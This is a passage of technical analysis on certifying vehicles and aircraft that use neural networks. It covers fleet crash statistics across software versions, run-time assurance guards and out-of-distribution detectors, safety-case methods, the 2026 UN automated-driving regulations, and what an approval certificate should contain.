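Every total so far combines miles driven by different versions of the software. More than 80% of Waymo's 271 million miles date from after 2024, so the earliest versions hardly affect the total, but the recent miles also come from more than one version. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* uses crash data from June 2025 to April 2026, which covers three software versions in less than a year.

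Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so a software version that stays in service for three months accumulates around 50 million. At the fleet's average rates, it would have about 34 injury crashes over that distance, enough to detect a doubling after an update. It would have an expected 0.5 serious-injury crashes, too few to detect a doubling. For deaths, each version provides only about as much evidence as Waymo had at the end of 2024.

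Combining miles from different software versions makes sense if each version is at least as safe as the one before. Developers can argue that they test every update against the situations that caused trouble earlier, and Waymo's results have been steady. It reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes at 170 million miles, 94% fewer at 220 million and 95% fewer at 271 million, while the reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment stayed at 82% or 83%.

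But these are running totals, which respond slowly to change. If the rate of airbag crashes had doubled during the last 50 million miles, the published reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. Separate crash counts and mileage for each software version would reveal such a change much sooner.

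## Conventional guards around a learned component

Each software update weakens the evidence from earlier miles, so a manufacturer that relies on service statistics always has evidence that lags behind its current software. Another approach is to build the system so that it stays safe even when the network is wrong. In run-time assurance, a conventionally verified monitor tracks the vehicle and takes control from the learned component when the vehicle nears a safety limit. The manufacturer can then seek approval for the whole system based on this monitor, without having to show that the network is correct.

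### The parts and their assurance levels

The learned controller drives in normal conditions. A monitor repeatedly checks how close the vehicle is to a safety limit. If the vehicle is too close, switching logic replaces the learned controller with a backup, which does something simple such as braking to a stop. Many designs also have an input manager, which checks data from untrusted sources before the monitor uses it.

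The guard needs the assurance level that the safety assessment would otherwise require of the network. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, give the example of a function that requires level A. The monitor, switch and backup must all reach level A, but the learned controller needs no assurance level. Run-time assurance therefore applies the same standard of rigour to small programs that engineers can trace and test in the ordinary way.

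Suppose a network steers towards an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, and the guard fails to stop the vehicle once in 100,000 such cases. If the two failures are independent, the vehicle hits an obstacle once in 100 million hours. By the 3/n rule, the manufacturer can support the network's figure with 3,000 hours of testing without a failure, instead of the 300 million hours needed to test the whole system. But if heavy rain blinds both the network and the guard in one out of every 1,000 cases where the network steers towards an obstacle, the collision rate is at least one per million hours, a hundred times the calculated figure.

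Nagarajan and colleagues warn that people easily mistake run-time assurance for a way of certifying the complex controller. Run-time assurance keeps the operation within safe bounds, but the network can still perform badly within them.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

The idea comes from control engineering. In 1998, Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan proposed the Simplex architecture so that engineers could upgrade a control system while it was running. If the new controller did not work correctly, a trusted one took over. Sha later described the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". The US Air Force Research Laboratory took up the approach for aircraft, and a study it published in 2013 used the name run-time assurance.

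ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017) turned the idea into an industry standard, F3269, for unmanned aircraft. The second edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to aspects of manned aircraft and to ground systems. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the kind of development evidence that DO-178C requires. Manufacturers can use as the unassured function car parts whose source code is unavailable. The standard is meant to let them upgrade that function with few changes to the approval. One of its worked examples is an autopilot based on machine learning.

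An applicant who follows F3269 must show that, in every condition where the learned controller will operate, a monitor can detect the controller's misbehaviour and a backup can keep the system safe. If either is missing for a condition, the applicant must develop it or exclude that condition from the ODD.

To relax the requirements on the backup controller, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation. Before the vehicle carries out the network's next command, the backup computes a plan for staying safe afterwards, and a checker tests it. If the plan passes, the vehicle carries out the command and stores the plan; otherwise, it follows the last plan that passed. The backup can therefore be a neural network too. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, this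 arrangement provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on the checker and its model of how the aircraft move, so those now need the strongest evidence.

Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024), of NASA, formally verify the Simplex arrangement itself. Authorities still have to accept such arguments, and Morris and Brat (2025), in *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance*, consider it unclear whether any path to certification exists for AI-enabled aerospace systems.

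### A guard for a vehicle that must not hit obstacles

Consider a delivery vehicle that travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) under the control of a neural network. Its guard has a range sensor, a monitor program and a direct connection to the brakes. Half a second passes between a measurement and the moment the brakes take hold, and they then slow the vehicle at 4 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

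v·t + v²/2a = 10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 4) = 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres

If the sensor can be wrong by half a metre, an obstacle that appears to be 18 metres away may be only 17.5 metres away, so the monitor must brake before the reading falls below 18 metres. The half second must include the interval between checks, because a monitor that checks only ten times a second may detect the obstacle a metre late. In effect, the monitor's switching condition is a barrier certificate of the kind described earlier.

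The claim that the vehicle won't hit a stationary obstacle now depends on conventional components:

| Claim | Component | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every obstacle in the path appears in the readings, with an error of at most 0.5 m | Range sensor | Measurements on objects of many sizes and materials |
| The program compares speed and distance correctly | Monitor | Traceable requirements, tests, possibly a proof |
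| The brakes take hold within 0.5 s | Monitor, switch, brakes | Timing analysis and measurement |
| Deceleration is at least 4 m/s² | Brakes and tyres | Brake tests, with an ODD limited to dry roads |
| The network cannot block the switch | Switch | Design review and deliberate fault tests |

None of this evidence concerns the network's weights or training data, so the manufacturer can retrain the network without producing the evidence again. Other safety claims still depend on the network, such as the claims that the vehicle stops at red lights and stays on its side of the road. A range sensor doesn't detect the colour of a light, so under the coverage rule the manufacturer would need another monitor for traffic lights or a route without them.

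### Experiments with taxiing aircraft

Researchers have tested such guards on Boeing's experimental taxiing network, which Fremont and colleagues searched for failures. The network uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a guard that Collins Aerospace developed for this network in the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency.

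Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means. One integrates the velocity from GPS, another finds the painted line by edge detection, and the third integrates the acceleration from inertial sensors. The system uses whichever estimate it rates most reliable at that moment. It also predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked, then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

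The team tested the guard with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. These runs show that the guard can handle a realistic training defect, but Cofer's slides don't include the number of runs or false alarms, so we can't estimate a failure rate from them.

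The programme continued with collision avoidance in the air. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a system in which a neural network and a conventional planner each propose a route around another aircraft. The guard predicts the paths of both aircraft and selects a plan that keeps them far enough apart. The tests included a moving storm cell and another intentionally defective network. NASA has also flown drones with a guard that runs independently of the unassured autopilot. Ancel (2024) reports that this guard can carry out contingency manoeuvres automatically or through the pilot.

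*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes a different kind of guard on the taxiing network, a monitor learned from 500 simulated runs. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. The monitor was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the conditions, that predicted whether the aircraft was about to break this rule. If so, control passed to a simple program standing in for a human driver.

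The first decision tree used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised the alarm mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused errors in the network's output. But in many simulations the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where black skid marks covered the centreline. More simulations would not have fixed this, because the tree's inputs did not include skid marks. When the researchers added them, the new monitor switched to the backup after ten time steps on a marked stretch, and the aircraft returned to the centre. A real aircraft would need a way to detect skid marks, preferably one that doesn't use the same camera.

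### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Many designs include a detector for unfamiliar inputs, often called an out-of-distribution detector. It compares each image with the training data, or looks for unusual activity inside the network, and raises an alarm if the network probably can't handle the image reliably. One example is the filter in the runway alignment design that Paul and colleagues examined. Such a detector is attractive as a monitor because it doesn't need a definition of a correct answer.

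However, unfamiliar images are not always the ones a network gets wrong. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) tested a related guard for the taxiing network. They extracted rules from the network that link certain patterns of neuron activity to large errors, and rejected any image that produced such a pattern. Of 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. The researchers divided position into five categories and heading into three, and counted how often the network chose the right one:

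| | All images | Images that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Position correct | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading correct | 70.0% | 76.0% |

The improvement is small. The detailed counts imply that about three quarters of the wrong positions and two thirds of the wrong headings got past the guard. The guard also rejected many good estimates, since the network had the right heading in about 42% of the rejected images.

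The system tries again with a new image after each rejection and aborts after a set number of consecutive rejections, ten in the published model. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate a very small probability of aborting and regard this as a sign that the fail-safe mechanism works. But their model treats successive rejections as independent, so with a rejection rate of 17.9%, ten in a row would occur about once in 30 million attempts. Low sun could make the guard reject every image for a minute, so aborts could be far more common than the model predicts. The analysis also assumes that the mix of images never changes, although handling such changes is one of the main reasons for having a detector.

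A learned detector therefore needs its own evidence: independent test data, rates of missed failures and false alarms, and a record of how engineers chose the threshold. Zheng and colleagues point out that calibrating a threshold in tests provides empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. As with scenario tests, the results hold only for the kinds of unfamiliarity that the testers thought of. The draft standard for learned components stops at level C, so there is no agreed way yet to use a learned detector to guard a level A function.

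Cofer's 2020 taxiing design avoids this problem. Its learned detector can only help the network regain control after a slowdown or halt, while the conventional monitors stay active. If the detector wrongly classifies an image as familiar, the monitors can intervene again.

### When the argument fails

A monitor that computes correctly can still be useless if its inputs come from the network it is supposed to check. For example, if the delivery vehicle's monitor took the distance to the nearest obstacle from the network's list of detected objects, it would not brake for a pedestrian the network had missed. Torfah and colleagues suggest that a monitor for the taxiing network should use data such as the weather and the time of day instead of the camera images or the network's output. Zheng and colleagues likewise note that when a large model turns images into a list of objects and relations,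 a monitor that reads the list is valid only if the list is.

The guard also needs a safe state it can reach in time. If a person steps out 10 metres ahead of the delivery vehicle, the brakes take hold after 5 metres and the vehicle is still moving at nearly 8 metres per second when it reaches the person. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so the German Aerospace Center's design for an unmanned cargo aircraft restricts flights to unpopulated areas and ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted zone. Ending the flight this way is acceptable when the aircraft carries only parcels, but an airliner's backup has to be able to fly and land the aircraft.

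False alarms can turn the backup into the usual controller. If the vehicle's monitor checks the distance ten times a second and gives one false alarm in 10,000 checks, it causes 3.6 unnecessary emergency stops an hour. Engineers could require three alarms in a row, but this adds 0.2 seconds of delay and raises the braking threshold from 18 to 20 metres. Torfah and colleagues accept some missed dangers as well as false alarms, because people tend to ignore a monitor that warns too often. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) includes gentler responses, such as slightly modifying a risky command instead of entering a "safe mode" that effectively ends the mission. Verifying these responses takes more work than verifying a full stop.

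Even a correct intervention can cause an accident. Hard braking can lead to a rear-end collision, and a human backup may not be ready to take over. Control can also switch repeatedly between the guard and the network, which engineers call chattering. A vehicle following a slow van might brake, drop back past the threshold distance, return control to the network, speed up and brake again. Designers can prevent this by returning control only at a distance clearly greater than the one that triggers braking. If there are several monitors, designers also need a rule for resolving conflicting commands, such as one to stop and another to clear a junction.

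### Independent sensors and a narrower ODD

Defenders of run-time assurance can answer most of these objections by giving the guard its own sensors and restricting where the vehicle operates. The guard's sensors should work on a different principle from the learned component's, since the same glare would affect a second camera. The software needs diversity too. *GURU* (2026), which applies Simplex to a hierarchy of AI agents, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry is a software fault shared by identical copies and the established defence is to use different designs.

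Conventional guards make the system more expensive and may also undermine the reason for using a network. Cofer asked in 2020 whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they can, because GPS can show that an aircraft is near the runway's edge even if it isn't precise enough to steer by. For a network that recognizes No Entry signs, a monitor could compare the aircraft's position with a map of closed areas. It would miss a sign that airport staff had put up that morning, and if the map were always complete, the aircraft would hardly need the network.

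The drawback of a wider ODD is easiest to see in the braking threshold. The wet-road figures below assume half the braking power, and the person walks towards the vehicle at 1.5 metres per second.

| Conditions | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| 10 m/s, dry road | 18 m |
| 10 m/s, wet road | 30.5 m |
| 10 m/s, wet road, person approaching | 39 m |
| 20 m/s, dry road | 60.5 m |

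A range sensor that is reliable up to 30 metres covers only the first row. To operate on wet roads with people approaching, the vehicle would have to slow to about 8.5 metres per second. A better sensor would restore the speed but not prevent unnecessary stops. On an ordinary city street there is nearly always something within 39 metres, such as a parked car on a bend or a person waiting at the kerb. A monitor that can't predict which of these will enter the vehicle's path would brake constantly, and forecasting what people will do is one of the tasks for which developers use learned components. The guard is therefore much easier to justify in a fenced depot, where the vehicle can drive slowly and the operator can keep people out of its way.

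## The safety case and the contents of a certificate

When the delivery vehicle leaves its fenced depot for an ordinary street, its conventional guard is no longer enough. The manufacturer has to rely on a neural network to detect pedestrians, and has to show that this is safe. No single kind of evidence is sufficient. Development records don't show that the network's errors are rare enough, and a proof about braking applies only once the vehicle has detected somebody. Crash statistics describe earlier software, and a guard protects only against hazards its sensors can measure.

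A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British engineering consultancy, describes a safety case for low-speed automated vehicles as containing a definition of the vehicles and their operation, safety analysis, test results, and evidence about the organisation's safety management. It must also explain why the combined evidence is complete enough to support the conclusion, which a set of test reports alone does not do. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 men, and the nuclear and railway industries use them too.

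A safety case consists of claims, evidence, arguments and assumptions. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the brakes take hold within half a second". Evidence is a document or measurement that directly supports a claim. An argument is the reason some claims or evidence support a higher claim. An assumption is something accepted without being shown to be true. Engineers usually draw the safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

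### One branch, from the street to a test result

Suppose the vehicle may travel at up to 10 metres per second on the dry streets of one district, in daylight. The branch of its safety case about pedestrians might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Level | Statement | Why it supports the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in this ODD | |
| Claim 2 | It hits a pedestrian at most once in 10 million km | The authority accepts this rate, and other branches cover the other hazards |
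| Claim 3 | It fails to stop for at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians who enter its path | Someone enters its path about once every 1,000 km |
| Claim 4 | The network fails to report at most 1 in 20,000 of them by a distance of 25 m | The other half of the allowance goes to planning and braking |
| Evidence | No failures in 60,000 recorded encounters | The 3/n rule, with 95% confidence |

Each step can fail for a different reason. The public authority decides whether one collision in 10 million kilometres is reasonable, and no test can settle that. The step from claim 3 to claim 2 depends on how often people enter the vehicle's path. If a school opens on the route and the rate rises to once every 200 kilometres, the vehicle will hit five times as many people with the same network.

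The 25 metres in claim 4 come from the braking calculation. The vehicle needs 18 metres to stop, including the allowance for sensor error, which leaves 7 metres, or 0.7 seconds, to confirm a detection over several images. It cannot stop in time for somebody who appears from behind a van 10 metres ahead. The safety case needs another branch for that hazard, perhaps with a rule that the vehicle slows down beside parked vans.

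The weakest inference is the last one, from the test result to claim 4. It assumes that the 60,000 encounters are independent and resemble those the vehicle will meet. If one pedestrian in 2,000 is carrying something large, such as a mattress, and the network misses half of these pedestrians, it fails to report 1 pedestrian in 4,000, which is five times the permitted rate. The test result would still be perfect if the recordings included no such pedestrians.

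Other kinds of evidence can strengthen this inference. Data records might show that nobody carrying a large object appears in the recordings, and an automated search in a simulator might find the failure. The manufacturer could also add a laser scanner. If the scanner catches all but 1 in 100 of the people whom the network misses, the network can be allowed to miss 1 in 200, and 600 encounters without a failure would be enough to support that rate. But the scanner's miss rate has to hold for people the network has missed, and testing the scanner on pedestrians in general would prove little about them because they may be hard for the scanner to detect too.

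The main claim is also less certain than the claims beneath it. If the safety case has ten branches and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%. To keep the total at 5%, each branch needs 99.5% confidence, and the pedestrian test grows from 60,000 encounters to about 106,000. This sum works for statistical evidence but not for a reviewer's judgement that a list of hazards is complete. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a whole argument, but Graydon and Holloway, of NASA, showed in 2017 that the proposals they examined could give implausible results. A single percentage for the whole safety case would therefore look more exact than it is.

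### Guidance for writing the argument

The best-known method for a learned component is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. Each of its six stages produces documents and a piece of the safety argument, which the team writes by filling in a template.

| Stage | Work on the pedestrian detector | What it yields |
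|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide which part of "stop for pedestrians" the network must handle | A description of the component and the safety requirements allocated to it |
| Safety requirements | Turn "report by 25 m" into limits on missed people and position errors | Requirements for the model, and a check that they are the right ones |
| Data | Specify, collect and label the images | Data requirements with reasons, three separate data sets, and a log of how the team made them |
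| Learning | Train networks and choose one | The model, a development log and internal test results |
| Verification | Test the model on data that its developers haven't seen | Verification results and a log of the methods |
| Deployment | Install the model and test it in the vehicle | Integration results and a log of erroneous behaviour |

Much of this resembles the W-shaped process in aviation. The main difference is that the AMLAS team must write down why each document supports the safety requirement. If the team collected pictures from only one summer, someone has to explain why that is enough, and a reviewer can disagree. AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the system's safety requirements as given, so if those are wrong, even a careful argument will only show that the component meets the wrong requirements.

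Borg and colleagues tried the method on a pedestrian emergency braking system in *Ergo, SMIRK Is Safe* (2023) and published the complete safety case. Their system ran only in a simulator, with a deliberately small ODD. The work shows that a team can complete every stage and that outsiders can read the result, but we can learn little from it about how hard the data stage would be on a real street.

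UL 4600, a standard that the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, covers the whole product. Its main author is Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. The standard requires a safety case and contains long lists of what the case must address, including hazards, the ODD, interaction with people, machine learning, software, testing, tools, maintenance and the product's whole life. It also requires measurements in service that would show if a claim were false, and an assessment by somebody independent of the case's authors. A reviewer who works through the lists might notice something the designers forgot, such as people carrying mattresses, before the vehicle encounters it.

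UL 4600 sets no pass/fail threshold for performance, such as a maximum collision rate, and no minimum distance for testing. One manufacturer could argue that one pedestrian collision in 10 million kilometres is acceptable, another that one in a million is, and both could conform. This is sensible for a standard that covers products as different as lorries and delivery robots. But a conformity certificate for UL 4600 shows only that an assessor found the argument complete and adequate, so a buyer still has to look up the rate that the manufacturer argued for.

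Assurance 2.0, by Bloomfield and Rushby, is a stricter way of writing safety cases. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists what Assurance 2.0 adds to the traditional safety case, including confirmation theory and "defeaters". A defeater is a recorded, specific reason to doubt a claim or inference. The team attaches it to the part of the argument in doubt and investigates. The team must then refute the doubt, change the system or the claim, or leave the doubt on record as a risk that somebody has accepted.

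The doubt about people carrying mattresses is a good defeater because the team can answer it with a number, at a small fraction of the cost of the original test. The team could stage 500 crossings by people carrying large objects. If the network misses none, the 3/n rule puts its miss rate for this group at no more than 0.6%. Since only one pedestrian in 2,000 is carrying such an object, the group would add at most 3 failures per million pedestrians, compared with an allowance of 50.

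Confirmation theory explains why the original test couldn't do this. A result supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A network that fails on 1 pedestrian in 20,000 has a 5% chance of completing 60,000 encounters without failing, while one that fails on 1 in 200,000 has a 74% chance, so a perfect score is good evidence that a network has the lower failure rate. But if nobody in the recordings carries a mattress, a network that can detect people carrying mattresses and one that can't are equally likely to get a perfect score, so the score is no evidence of whether a network can detect them.

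### What the UN rules ask of manufacturers

The safety case is now part of international vehicle rules. In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on vehicle standards, approved UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, two parallel texts on automated driving systems. Both apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within an ODD, including those that may ask a person to take over. No. 185 is formally still a draft. According to the United Nations notice (2026), it will count as adopted six months after 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the vehicles No. 185 covers as cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, so the delivery vehicle would probably fall under it.

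The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria (session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The manufacturer must therefore produce several kinds of evidence about itself and its vehicle.

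A safety management system is required, meaning audited processes for finding and reducing risk over the vehicle's whole life. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft global technical regulation (GTR) calls for regular independent audits, both internal and external. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, objected that the January draft specified neither the auditors' qualifications nor how often audits should take place. The processes must also cover suppliers, which matters for a learned component because another company may have labelled its training images.

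The manufacturer must also test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The rules on simulator credibility even require documentation of the qualifications of the people who run the simulation tools. An authority may then run its own confirmatory tests, but the draft doesn't require them or precisely define which scenarios they should include.

Under the draft, the safety case consists of a description of the system, a safety concept, and an argument made of claims, reasons and evidence. Someone independent must review the case. The authority then examines it and can ask for demonstrations or more tests. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) states that the overall goal is for the system to match or exceed a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk.

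The requirements for driving are also qualitative. Sidley quotes the rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Other rules cover obeying traffic law, responding to relevant objects and reducing the severity of unavoidable crashes. Even the definitions require judgement. In May 2026 the experts discussed a proposal to count animals as road users, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the decision, though an annex to the draft already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

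Vehicles must carry a data recorder that protects its contents against manipulation and lets investigators retrieve them in a standard format. Manufacturers have to monitor the fleet after launch and report what they find. The law firm Bennett Jones, writing on Mondaq (2026), summarises the deadlines:

| Report | When | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | Promptly | A critical event |
| Follow-up | Within 30 days, where the rules require one | More information on the event |
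| Periodic report | Every year | Data on safety performance |

Reportable events include collisions, driving outside the ODD, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications. If the delivery vehicle keeps driving after rain has started, the manufacturer may have to report it even though nobody was hurt. Such a report helps check the safety case, because it can contradict one of the case's claims long before there is enough injury data to do so. The rules assume that the software doesn't learn while it drives.

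Industry and consumer groups both dislike the vagueness of "competent and careful human driver", but they want different remedies. The Alliance says that nobody can yet measure it and would rather rely on the absence of unreasonable risk. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants the US regulator to add objective criteria and have independent experts check the safety case. It warns that safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance is right that the driver standard has no numerical threshold, but neither does its alternative, so the choice between them matters less than who decides whether a manufacturer has met the standard.

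The Alliance and Consumer Reports also disagree about reporting requirements. The Alliance complains that the draft's injury threshold, "medical attention", could cover somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a car may need towing only because a sensor broke. Consumer Reports wants more information, including the miles driven in automated mode. The two demands are compatible, because a regulator could raise the thresholds for single events and still require mileage.

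The experts have written a guidance document that explains what evidence would satisfy each requirement. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) lists the structure of the safety case, test environments and monitoring among its subjects. The World Forum will consider the document in November 2026, with possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). An earlier draft was meant to explain the requirements without adding new ones, so the guidance won't set a binding number for the careful driver standard.

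A second phase of drafting has already begun, and two of the papers for the October 2026 meeting are relevant to safety cases. In one, the European Commission looked for early signs of danger that manufacturers could monitor before crashes occur, using data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of ordinary drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The measure is good enough to reveal a worsening trend across a fleet, but not to identify individual dangerous drives reliably, because normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most alarms would be false. The drivers were also human, and a computer may be able to follow more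 closely without the same danger.

In the other paper, Japan raises the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task from camera images to decisions. The pedestrian branch above assumes that detection can be tested separately from planning and braking. An end-to-end model may have no output that means "pedestrian at 25 metres", and claim 4 would then have nothing to refer to. The manufacturer could still test whether the whole vehicle stops, but the argument would lose the smaller claims that make it easier to check. Japan proposes to identify the issues first and then consider whether such systems need their own requirements.

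### What a certificate should contain

The safety case may run to thousands of pages, and most people who rely on the certificate will never see the safety case itself. The certificate should therefore record what they need to know and identify the evidence precisely enough for an authority to find it. The table uses the delivery vehicle as an example. "Required" means existing type-approval rules or the new UN texts require the manufacturer to supply the information or the authority to record it, though not necessarily in a public document. "Proposed" means the field goes beyond those rules.

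| Field | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| System and model version | Vehicle type, sensors, software 4.2, and a digital fingerprint of the network's weights | Vehicle and software identification required; fingerprint of the weights proposed |
| Intended function | Delivers parcels without a driver | Required |
| ODD | Named streets, daylight, dry road, up to 10 m/s | Required |
| Claims and confidence | At most 1 pedestrian in 20,000 not reported by 25 m, with 95% confidence | Safety claims required; numerical confidence proposed |
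| Evidence and who checked it | Test report 17, repeated by a named laboratory | Evidence and independent review required; naming the checker of each item proposed |
| Assumptions | Someone enters the vehicle's path once per 1,000 km | Proposed as a separate list; good safety cases contain one |
| Known limits | Weaker on people carrying large objects | ODD limits required; list of known weaknesses proposed |
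| Monitoring duties | Report critical events, follow up within 30 days, send annual data | Required |
| Permitted changes | New maps allowed; new weights need fresh tests | Control of updates required; list agreed beforehand proposed |
| Expiry | Two years, or 5 million km | Partly required, for certificates covering management processes; proposed for the driving system |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Two unexplained failures to detect a pedestrian | General legal grounds exist; measured triggers proposed |
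| Issuer and liability | Name of the authority, and who answers for which mistake | Issuer required; division of liability proposed |
| Machine-readable form | A signed file with all the fields above | Partly required in the EU; proposed for the safety argument |

Existing rules are strongest on a system's intended use and what happens after launch. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles tie approval to defined use cases and require an information document from the manufacturer. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires manufacturers to identify the software relevant to an approval and limits the certificate for their update processes to three years.

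Certificates are weakest in the fields a reader needs to judge how far to trust the claims. Without a confidence level, a miss rate from 600 encounters looks the same as one from 60,000. A list of assumptions is even more useful, because the operator can use it to decide what to monitor. If a school opens on the street and more people begin to cross, the operator can see that the certificate no longer applies there. The list also makes withdrawing the certificate less arbitrary, because everyone knows in advance which findings would undermine the approval.

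Manufacturers have reasons to resist. The Alliance fears that competitors could learn from a detailed safety case and that lawyers could use its admissions in court. It suggests redacted versions for the public. The fields in the table would suit a redacted version, because the function, ODD, claims, assumptions and known limits reveal little about how the network works. The authority could keep the test data and design documents confidential. The risk of lawsuits is harder to remove. An injured person's lawyer can use a weakness the company has recorded, which gives companies a reason not to look for weaknesses. A legislator could reduce this incentive by treating a failure to investigate at least as severely as a recorded doubt.

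### Certificates that a computer can read

Most certificates are written for people to read. The EU has begun to change this for ordinary vehicles. From July 2026, manufacturers must supply the certificate of conformity as structured electronic data. This file identifies the vehicle and its approved characteristics, but it doesn't contain the argument that an automated driving system is safe.

In 2013, Schneider and Trapp proposed conditional safety certificates, a more ambitious scheme in which each component carries a file with several guarantees and the conditions for each one. The delivery vehicle's camera system might guarantee that it reports pedestrians by the time they are 25 metres away in dry weather, and 20 metres away in rain. When the rain sensor detects water, the vehicle looks up the second guarantee and calculates a new speed limit. With half the braking power, the same half-second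 delay and the same sensor error, it can stop within 20 metres only at speeds below 8 metres per second. Engineers would have checked all these combinations in advance, and the vehicle only selects the one that applies.

Other proposals concern the safety argument. The Object Management Group, a software standards body, has published a common data format for safety cases, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel. A European research project, DEIS, developed "digital dependability identities", files that hold a component's safety information and accompany it from supplier to manufacturer. If researchers discovered wrong labels in a widely used set of pedestrian images, an authority with such files could find every approved vehicle whose safety argument depends on those images. With paper certificates, it would have to write to every manufacturer and wait for replies.

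A program can check that each claim has evidence attached, that the test report refers to the installed model version, and that the component's ODD covers the vehicle's. People make mistakes in these tedious checks. A program can't easily check whether 60,000 recordings represent the streets of a district, so a machine-readable certificate helps least with the weakest inference in the pedestrian branch. Reviewers who see that the program's checks have passed may also skip the part that needs their judgement.

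### Do safety cases confirm what their authors already believe?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She argued that analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. A manufacturer also has a financial stake in the system being found safe, and its engineers have spent years on the product.

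Psychologists have found this habit in much simpler tasks. In an experiment Peter Wason published in 1960, participants had to discover a rule about sequences of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. Many guessed "numbers that go up by two" and tested it with sequences such as 8, 10, 12, which fitted. The true rule was "increasing numbers". Only 6 of the 29 participants found it without first announcing a wrong rule, because the others had mostly tried examples that fitted their guess. A team makes the same mistake if it tests its detector on the kinds of pedestrian it had in mind when collecting the training data.

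The most damaging evidence from practice is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the work as paperwork. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open and a further 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, failed to check the work properly.

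One example can't show how common the problem is, and other methods of approval fail too. The Boeing 737 MAX was approved mainly by checking compliance with detailed requirements, and its reviewers also accepted a mistaken belief about how a system and its pilots would behave. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and understandable to the people who run the equipment. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that authors would begin with the danger instead of the conclusion.

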